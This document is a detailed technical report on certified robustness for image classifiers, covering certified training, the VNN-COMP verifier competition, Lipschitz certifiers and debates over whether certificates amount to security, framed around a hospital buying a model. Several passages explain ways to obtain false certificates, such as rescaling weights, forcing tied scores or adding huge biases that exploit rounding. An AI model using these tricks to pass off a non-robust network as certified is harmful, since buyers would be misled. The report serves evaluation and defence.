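$$L(\text{attack}) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(\text{bounds})$$

For each training image, the program calculates the lowest possible margin against each incorrect label, computes the loss as if all those margins occurred at once, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. When the loss is small enough, the program has a proof of robustness for that image.

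appliedAI, a German AI organisation, traces the idea to early work on networks with two layers. One bound from that work could certify fewer than 10% of inputs on adversarially trained networks, even at a very small radius. When the researchers added the same bound to the training loss, it began to yield useful certificates.

Training on bounds from the start tends to fail because the intervals in an untrained network are enormous. Developers therefore begin with ordinary training, raise the radius gradually from zero, and choose initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too wide. Keeping the intervals narrow also limits what the network can learn. Every weight widens the intervals in proportion to its size, whether or not it helps classification, so training shrinks useful weights along with harmful ones. This is the main reason certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered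 images.

CROWN's bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but training with them has mostly not produced better networks. Melis and De Palma both cite earlier work that attributes this to how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Interval bounds change smoothly, but a tighter method may switch to a different line when a ReLU's range shifts slightly, which makes its bound jump. In the small network at ε = 0.14, a switch from slope 0 to slope 1 moves the lowest margin from −0.18 to 0.02. Gradient methods work badly when the loss jumps. Training with interval bounds also produces networks on which those bounds are fairly tight, so their looseness matters less by the end of training.

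The rule has exceptions. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several methods with the same automated search. One of them, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it reached 60.9% certified accuracy and 76.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), compared with 56.0% and 69.2% for plain IBP. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was about one percentage point lower than IBP's.

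### Mixing attacks with bounds

The best recent methods combine both approximations of the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(\text{attack}) + \alpha\,L(\text{bounds})$$

SABR runs an attack, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the adversarial image it finds, instead of over the whole allowed region. TAPS splits the network in two, trains the earlier layers with interval bounds, and attacks the later ones. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because they come from a complete verifier that checks the trained network.

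The weight α controls the trade-off. Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 for a network trained on small photographs. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network made fewer mistakes, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the new network is trained on attacked images to match the probabilities the teacher gives for the originals. A separate term in the loss uses interval bounds. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead trains the network so that its internal values resemble the teacher's.

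### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares networks trained in these ways. "Robust" means accuracy under AutoAttack, which some groups did not report. The figures for adversarial training and CC-Dist come from De Palma, and those for IBP come from Kaulen and colleagues. The MTL-IBP networks come from the 2026 competition. SortNet, whose result Melis and colleagues cite, is designed to limit how steeply its output can change.

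| Radius | Training method | Clean | Robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% (500 images) |
| 2/255 | IBP | 69.2% | – | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.5% | – | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | – | 35.4% |
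| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.2% | – | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |

At 2/255, a developer who switches from adversarial training to one of the mixed methods loses five to nine percentage points of clean accuracy and gains proofs for about two thirds of the test images. At 8/255, the loss is at least 21 points. The resulting network mislabels over 40% of unaltered images, so it is of little practical use even with proofs for the others.

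Certified accuracy at 8/255 has also barely improved. A version of IBP from 2021 certified 35.0% of images, and the best result for an ordinary ReLU network in the table is 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned versions of the oldest methods still offer some of the best trade-offs at this radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius, and SortNet's lead of more than four points is consistent with that.

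Small differences in the table mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the results was up to half a point. Most groups also choose their training settings using results on the test images, which inflates the figures. When Kaulen's group repeated their search using separate images to choose the settings, every method had worse test results at 2/255. Results for the same method can also differ considerably when different groups train with it. De Palma's runs of CC-Dist certified 64.4% of images on average, while Melis and colleagues, using a different teacher, certified 59.8%.

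The time limit also affects the score. One of the competition's MTL-IBP networks is a wider version of the one in the table. At 2/255, the verifier certified the wider network on 60.3% of the images and reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.3%. The wider network may be the more robust of the two, but this limit is too short to tell.

### The largest networks

Most of this research uses a seven-layer network and 32 by 32 pixel images. De Palma also trained networks on a 64 by 64 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at the hospital's radius of 1/255. The best method reached 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy. The hospital's task should be easier because it has only two labels, but its X-rays have about twelve times as many input values as the 64 by 64 images.

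Verifiers can process much larger networks than researchers can train for certification. The 2026 competition included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, on full-size ImageNet pictures. Tools had to answer 18 questions about it, some about changes to a single pixel and others about changes to all 150,528 input values. The winner's total score implies that it settled at least one question about every network in the main track, including VGG16. This is far from certifying the classifier on thousands of ordinary images.

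A network's design affects how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. The competition's vision transformers, which contain operations harder to bound than a ReLU, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their creators shrank them because full-size ones would be too difficult to verify.

### VNN-COMP and its file formats

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 24 benchmarks (sets of problems) with 3,373 questions in total. The benchmarks covered image classifiers and networks for power grids, databases and aircraft. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

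Each question consists of two files and a time limit. One file contains the network in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models, and the other states the property in VNN-LIB, a language for stating conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For an X-ray, it would list the allowed range of every brightness value and state that the score for "atelectasis" is at least as high as the score for "no atelectasis". A tool proves robustness by showing that no input meets all these conditions, and refutes it by finding one that does.

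Until 2026, VNN-LIB had no precise grammar. Every team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed in what they accepted. Version 2.0 defined a precise grammar, included VNN-LIB parsers for use in several programming languages, and added support for properties that involve more than one network. All the main benchmarks were available in the new version.

The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. Each benchmark counts equally in the ranking, and the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points.

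α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it had no wrong answers on record. A deliberately simple entry, which runs an attack and then α-CROWN without any splitting, solved 1,551 questions. Nearly half of the problems are thus within reach of basic methods.

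### Wrong answers

For most questions, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When two tools give different answers, the organisers ask for the counterexample that one of them reported, run the network on that input, and check whether the conditions hold.

Rounding errors complicate this check. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a condition by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

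Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and still finished fourth. α,β-CROWN and CORA gave one each.

A false proof is much harder to catch than a false counterexample, because exposing it requires another tool to find an input that contradicts it. For example, the entry SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. SobolBox reported 204 proofs in the main track, but the organisers recorded only two errors of any kind for it.

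Two benchmarks address this weakness. Manino's consists of logic puzzles, half solvable and half not, with known answers. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The organisers plan to look into scoring future competitions against known answers.

### VNN-COMP as a standard test

An assessor could adopt much of this procedure unchanged. The two files define the claim unambiguously, including the norm, the radius and the scale of the pixel values. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, so a certifying body could run the same test on its own machines. If the verifier refutes a claim, anyone with the network can confirm the result in seconds.

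The competition, however, ranks verifiers rather than assessing networks. The teams vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the benchmark authors often leave out images that are easy to certify. A certifying body would still have to decide which images to test, at what radius, and what share of them must pass. It would also have to set the time limit and the hardware, since both affect how many proofs a verifier can finish. A short time limit may be enough. When Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, verifying their best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and they still identified the same set of best networks.

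The assessor would have to take a positive result on trust, because VNN-COMP does not require a record of the proof that a simpler program could check. Its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until then, a standard could require two verifiers to agree before it accepts a certificate. The two would need to be independent, and some verifiers are not. For example, α,β-CROWN and the simple entry calculate their bounds with the same software library, so a bug there could lead both to the same false proof.

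## Lipschitz-bounded networks and a certifier that was proved correct

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is a large program, and an assessor has little to check a "proved" result against. A developer can make the proof much simpler by limiting in advance how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Certifying an image then takes a subtraction and a division, and the program that does this is short enough for researchers to prove correct.

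### From a rate of change to a radius

A network F, which turns an image x into a list of scores, has Lipschitz constant L if the scores never move more than L times as far as the image does:

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known constant, give the resulting certificate. If A is the predicted label and B the runner-up, no change with an ℓ2 size below

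$$r = \frac{F_A(x) - F_B(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the label. Suppose L is 1 and the gap between the two scores is 0.4. The attacker closes the gap most efficiently by lowering A's score by 0.2 and raising B's by 0.2. The list of scores then moves by √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, so the image must move at least that far. The formula gives the same result, 0.4/√2.

The certificate uses scores the network already computes, so it needs only one forward pass. It has no failure probability and requires no search that could time out. The same argument works for ℓ∞ changes if L is measured in that norm and √2 is replaced by 2.

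Randomised smoothing uses the same principle. When Φ⁻¹ converts a label's vote share into standard deviations, the result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The gap between two labels therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the smoothing radius.

### Building the limit into the network

Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is usually large and hard to calculate. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. A ReLU's constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the network, but often a very loose one, because one layer may shrink the vector that the previous layer stretches most.

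A large gap between a network's scores guarantees little robustness unless its Lipschitz constant is small. Brau's group found that an ordinary network gave the top label of one CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2, yet a change of size 0.07 to the image could erase that lead. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

Designers therefore often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any number of them in a row. During training, a penalty in the loss can pull the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Alternatively, the program can compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the parameter could be the angle of a rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026)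 uses a third method, in which the optimiser moves the weights only along the surface that orthogonal matrices form.

Attention, the central operation in most language models, does not fit this scheme. It multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Researchers have built variants with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image classifiers.

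Training must also widen the gaps between scores. GloRo nets (short for "globally robust"), which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, do this with an extra "abstain" class. The abstain class's score is the runner-up's score plus L√2 · ε. Suppose L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5. For a radius ε of 0.2, the abstain score is about 0.78, so the network returns its top label, which is certified. For a radius of 0.3, the abstain score is about 0.92, so the network abstains. The loss counts abstentions as errors, so training widens the gap between the top scores. When the network is used, the inputs on which it abstains form the buffer zone between classes that global robustness requires.

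### Scale and accuracy

Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu's group trained networks with one billion and two billion parameters. The table gives their best results at four combinations of dataset and ℓ2 radius. The group used separate networks for the two ImageNet radii and added synthetic images to the CIFAR-10 training data.

| Dataset | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
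|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing still does better on ImageNet, where even the original 2019 method certified 37% of images at radius 1. Hu and colleagues reply that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses. They add that most tests of smoothing have used 1,000 images or fewer because sampling takes so much computation.

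Larger networks may narrow the gap. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. The hospital would need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.52, which is larger than any in the table, although a task with two labels may allow wider gaps than one with 1,000.

### Errors in a published certifier

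The certificate is reliable only if the program that computes L and compares the scores is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, examined the code published with GloRo nets and found that an attacker could make it issue false certificates.

One bug affected networks with small weights. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector at each step of its estimate of L. If the true length was much smaller than that, the estimate shrank. Tobler's group took an ordinary, non-robust classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. The two changes cancel out, so the network's true L stayed about the same, but the computed L became tiny. The code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The group found adversarial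 examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

Another bug was that when the code looked for the best rival to the top label, it excluded every label tied with the top one. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the code certified the answer at any radius, even though a minute change can switch the label when scores are tied. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an image that produces a tie, and the group did so for networks trained on three datasets. They also found that rounding could reduce the computed constant to zero when weights were extremely small, so the code would again certify any radius.

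Fixing these bugs would not have been enough, because the usual way of estimating a spectral norm can give too low a value. The power method starts with a random vector, repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to turn the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch, and then measures how much the layer lengthens that vector. No vector can be lengthened by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 0.8 when the true value is 1, the radius calculated from a gap of 0.4 is 0.35 when it should be 0.28.

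Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this step several times. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Finally, it takes one square root for each squaring to return to the original scale.

A layer that multiplies one input by 3 and leaves the other unchanged has a spectral norm of 3. The table shows both estimates, with the power method starting from the vector (1, 1).

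| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

The power method and Gram iteration both converge quickly, but only Gram iteration is safe to stop early. If the power method started from (0, 1), it would return 1 at every iteration.

### What the Dafny proof covers

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each part of a program must do and an automatic prover checks that the code does so for every possible input. They proved that the computed constants are never too small, and that whenever the program certifies a list of scores at some radius, every input within that ℓ2 distance of the original input receives the same label.

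The proof assumes a few textbook facts about matrices, including that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the constants that layers usually add to their weighted sums). It also treats the network as if it computed with exact real numbers.

The program uses exact fractions, which makes it slow. On a laptop, it took 17 minutes to compute the constants for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The constants have to be computed only once per network, and each image then takes about 8 milliseconds. Compared with the unverified code, the safe constants lower certified accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points on digits and 0.22 on CIFAR-10.

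The restriction to simple networks is a much bigger drawback. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 36.0% at radius 0.14, less than half of LipNeXt's. Developers must currently choose between the more accurate network and the certificate that has been more thoroughly proved.

### Rounding errors

Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can make a certified radius too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples inside such radii in up to 15% of attempts against a neural network. Calculating with exact fractions, or with intervals instead of single numbers, prevents this error.

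Rounding in the network can also invalidate a certificate, even if the certifier makes no errors. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this for complete verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Lipschitz certificates seemed less vulnerable because they usually understate the true radius, which leaves some margin for rounding error.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that slack protected the Dafny certifier, which he helped write. On normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people use in practice, he found none for ordinary test images.

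Murray then altered the networks as a dishonest developer might. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel out, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in its scores before the subtraction. The digit classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the approved images, he found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. On CIFAR-10, the same trick produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

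Murray also built a certifier that accounts for these errors. It approves an image only if the gap between scores exceeds the largest change that the Lipschitz constant allows plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere within the radius. It rejected every false certificate he had found. On digits, certified accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. The CIFAR-10 figure rose to 27.5% when the certifier ran the network once more per image in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. The program also computes the constants for that network in 20 seconds instead of 19 hours.

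Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the certifier is ordinary Python code that has not been proved correct. An assessor can therefore use proved code that assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, or unproved code that allows for rounding. Murray's certifier approved no images with 16-bit numbers, though developers increasingly use such formats to save computing time. Hu's group trained LipNeXt in one of them, and Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

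Most bound-propagation verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### Proofs for an independent checker

A complete verifier contains far more code than the certifier that Tobler's group proved correct, so proving one correct in the same way is hardly feasible. Researchers have proved some components correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the central part of a verifier called VERAPAK, but not for the interchangeable routines it calls. *TorchLean* (2026) provides proofs for interval bounds and a basic form of CROWN, while work on the full α,β-CROWN continues.

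The alternative is to check each answer instead of the program. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended the verifier Marabou to record a proof that a small, separate program can check. The proof is a tree of the cases the verifier split the problem into. For every final case, it lists multipliers that combine the network's equations into an obvious contradiction.

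In the earlier two-ReLU network, with margin m = h₂ − h₁ − 0.5 and ε = 0.14, the verifier had to split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. When x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the checker follows the proof by adding the equation h₂ = x₁ + x₂ to the one for m and subtracting h₁ = x₁ − x₂, which gives m = 2x₂ − 0.5. This is at least 0.02, and a counterexample would need m ≤ 0, so no counterexample exists in this case. The checker does the same for the other case and confirms that the two cases cover every allowed input. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

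The drawback is that a proof can contain a huge number of cases and intermediate results. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed intermediate results that the final argument did not use. This shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but made the verifier 7% to 20% slower.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that it should meet a higher standard than the verifier, ideally with a proof of its own correctness. They note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote that checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language with a built-in prover. They proved the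 core of the new checker correct but left the proof for the whole program to future work. On 90 questions about a robot's navigation network, it took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original. Even an exact checker confirms only the verifier's reasoning about an idealised network and does not account for rounding in the real one.

### What a standard should require of the tool

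A standard's requirements should depend on the type of tool. A Lipschitz certifier is short enough that a standard could require code that has been proved correct and Lipschitz constants that are guaranteed upper bounds, which would rule out the power method. For a bound-propagation verifier, the standard could require a proof file for every positive result and list the accepted proof checkers. Aviation authorities already use a comparable process, tool qualification, for software whose errors could go unnoticed.

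A certificate should also name the number format, software and hardware that the network will use. If the hospital converted a certified 32-bit network to 16 bits to run it on a cheaper machine, the certificate would no longer apply. Murray's method assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately in the standard way, but many graphics cards combine operations or change their order.

How much rounding matters depends on who supplies the weights. A developer who tests an honestly trained 32-bit network for internal use can probably ignore it, because Murray found no false certificates for ordinary images at practical radii. A hospital that buys a network cannot rule out deliberate tampering, so a standard for buyers has to include the rounding bound.

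An accreditation body could also keep a collection of networks that can expose errors in certifiers, such as Tobler's rescaled digit classifier, networks with tied scores and Murray's networks with huge biases. Any tool that certified a known counterexample would fail. The tests would be quick to run, but they would catch only kinds of error that are already known.

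## Whether certified robustness amounts to security

A system can still be open to attack when its certificate is true and its certifier has no bugs. Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that today's certified guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security". Mangal, Leino and colleagues had defended certificates of robustness to small-norm changes in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). The two groups disagree about what a defender may assume about the attacker and how much a guarantee with narrow conditions is worth, but they hardly dispute each other's mathematics.

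### Stability and correctness

A pointwise certificate can be valid even if the label is wrong. The hospital cannot tell from the calculation whether the X-ray is unaltered and correctly labelled, unaltered and wrongly labelled, or already altered.

Suppose an X-ray shows atelectasis, and the nearest image that the network labels "no atelectasis" is 1/255 away in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker changes the X-ray by 3/255, and the network labels the altered image "no atelectasis". If the nearest image that the network labels "atelectasis" is 2/255 from the altered one, a verifier can certify the wrong label at any radius below 2/255. Altered inputs may tend to lie closer to a boundary and so have smaller radii, but Cullen's group stress that no theorem supports using a small radius to detect them.

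Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label with probability 0.75. With two labels and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image, including a blank one, a radius of 0.34. The group conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

### What a bounded attacker cannot do

Mangal and colleagues prove two guarantees, one for a system in use and one for a test set.

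In use, the system tries to certify each incoming image at radius ε and rejects any image it cannot certify. If an attacker changed an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered image. A certificate for the altered image therefore also covers the original, so the attacker has not changed the label the model gives. In the example above, a system that required a radius of 3/255 would have rejected the altered X-ray.

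Cullen's group accept this result. Its weak point is the premise that the change to the X-ray stays within a set limit, because the hospital cannot calculate from the image how much someone has changed it. An attacker who controls the image file can change each value by three steps as easily as by one. The theorem is useful where something outside the network limits how much an attacker can change, and elsewhere the hospital has to guess the limit.

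The guarantee for test sets concerns certified accuracy. By that measure, the constant classifier scores only 50% on a test set split evenly between two labels. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker limited to ε can push the network's expected accuracy below its certified accuracy, provided that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and no change within ε alters the true label. Certified accuracy measured on a finite test set has a margin of error. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, puts this margin at about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and 6 points for 500.

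The floor is an average over patients like those in the test set. It therefore supports a decision to buy the network but cannot show whether the label on an individual X-ray is right.

### Attackers, users and buyers

Cullen and colleagues report that access to certificates can make a model easier to attack, and they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. Mangal's group do not address this risk. It matters most when the attacker lacks the model's weights, since anyone who has them can compute the certificates. A standard could let developers publish certified accuracy while only the assessor sees the certified radii for individual images.

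Users may also read too much into the word "guarantee". A hospital that believes its network is certified against attack may neglect other precautions. Cullen's group argue that such complacency could cancel the benefit of partial protection. They reject the defence that certificates are for specialists, because managers without technical training will read them too. They support this by analogy with differential privacy, a method of limiting what published data reveal about individuals, where guarantees can be used as advertising. The claim is plausible, but they do not measure how buyers interpret robustness certificates. Prescribed wording could reduce the risk by stating the norm, the radius and that a certified label may be wrong.

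Buyers also lack criteria for choosing a method. Papers seldom compare memory, running time and parallelisability between kinds of certificate, and VNN-COMP leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Even the radius is hard to interpret, because an ℓ2 radius of 2 may enclose all the other images in one dataset and none in another.

Mangal and colleagues argue that Lipschitz certificates suit live checks because smoothing and most verifiers are too slow. They also argue that buyers need not give up accuracy forever, because for data whose classes are at least 2ε apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust, and certifiable with a simple Lipschitz check. This theorem does not provide a way to train such a function, and LipNeXt is still far from achieving this on ImageNet. The theorem is a reason to continue the research, but it does not help a hospital choose a product now.

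Their argument that robustness is a sign of quality is stronger. A network that changes its diagnosis because of invisible noise is relying on something no radiologist would use, and larger models still have this problem. Cullen's group do not dispute this.

### The neural-interface study

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, reports a case in which models passed certification but failed at their task. The study tested brain-computer interfaces that infer an imagined movement from electrical activity on the scalp. For each of nine people, Bindra trained EEGNet, a network with 2,484 parameters, on one recording session and tested it on another. There were four possible movements, so guessing would score 25%.

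EEGNet classified 59.4% of unaltered recordings correctly. A projected gradient attack lowered its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points at ε = 0.05, 25.7 points at ε = 0.25 and 56.4 points at ε = 1, but the certificate passed for every person at every ε.

However, this certificate only checked that the network's scores moved by no more than L · ε, where L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Every network passes that check by definition, however large L is. Certifying the label requires the gap between the top two scores to exceed about √2 · L · ε. Bindra also tested this condition, and no recording met it at any ε above zero. An ordinary Lipschitz certifier would therefore have certified none of the recordings, which would have been a useful warning.

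Bindra describes the result as a gap rather than a contradiction and attributes part of it to a loose L, calculated by multiplying the layers' constants. Two older decoders lost 33.5 and 24.4 points at ε = 0.25, so EEGNet is not the only fragile decoder. Neither had a certificate, so their losses add no evidence about certification.

The study shows how people could read too much into a certificate, which is what worries Cullen's group. A vendor could truthfully advertise a "valid Lipschitz certificate at ε = 0.25" for a decoder that is wrong two thirds of the time under attack. A standard can prevent this by accepting only certificates that guarantee the predicted label won't change, and by requiring vendors to report certified accuracy with them. Bindra also found that simulated sensor noise, with no attacker, cut accuracy by up to 31.9 points, so a medical device would also need tests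 for ordinary faults.

### Rotations, patches and physical changes

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge in it, which switches some pixels from dark to light. The change is far outside a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius, although a person reads the picture the same way. Mangal and colleagues point to work that describes the rotation by its angle and certifies every angle up to a limit. The attacker then chooses one number instead of 150,528 pixel values, and existing methods for bounding a model's outputs can be adapted.

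They doubt that anyone can certify the general property "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They answer the objection that small norms are artificial by arguing that robustness to small-norm changes is a minimum requirement and a basis for other certificates. This is right, but it leaves the defender to list each kind of change separately. Neither a small norm nor a rotation angle covers the redrawn chest X-rays that clinicians read the same way as the originals.

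In a patch attack, the attacker may completely change one small region of an image. A patch covering 2.4% of a 224 by 224 colour image contains about 3,600 values. If all of them switch between black and white, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 60, while the largest smoothing radius in the original ImageNet experiments was around 3. Patches therefore need their own certificates. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines one as a lower limit on the quality of a model's predictions that holds whatever the attacker puts in the patch and whichever allowed region it occupies.

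PatchCleanser, which *CertMask* (2025) uses as its leading comparison, obtains such a guarantee by covering parts of the image with masks. Wherever a patch of the permitted size appears, at least one mask hides it completely. An assessor can certify a test image if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch to that image, the network still gives the right label under the mask that hides the patch. Another mask may leave the patch visible and lead to a wrong label, but adding the first mask restores the right one, so PatchCleanser discards the wrong label.

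*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested this method with patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, because normally trained networks misclassify partly covered signs. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Certifying each image took 666 runs of the network, one for each of the 36 masks and each pair of masks.

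The experiments used only digital patches. Since the certificate holds for any patch content, it would also cover a printed sticker that fits within an allowed region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It would not cover glare across the whole sign or a second sticker elsewhere.

Some defences offer only detection, meaning they either keep the right label or raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared several of these and found that one defence's certified accuracy fell sharply as patches got larger.

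Assessors usually compute patch certificates on clean test images, so the results don't show how a defence handles an image that already has a patch on it. *MRCert* (2026) tests this case by taking patched images that fool the undefended network and measuring how many of them the defence both labels correctly and certifies. This partly answers Cullen's group, but the certificates still apply only to the assumed kind of patch.

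### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering the examples a model learns from. A poisoned network can still receive pointwise certificates, so certificates against poisoning must cover every model that training could have produced from an altered dataset.

In the most practical method, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the label. The label with the most votes wins. Altering one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. That vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore withstands k altered examples. If 100 models vote 80 to 20, the answer withstands up to 29 altered examples.

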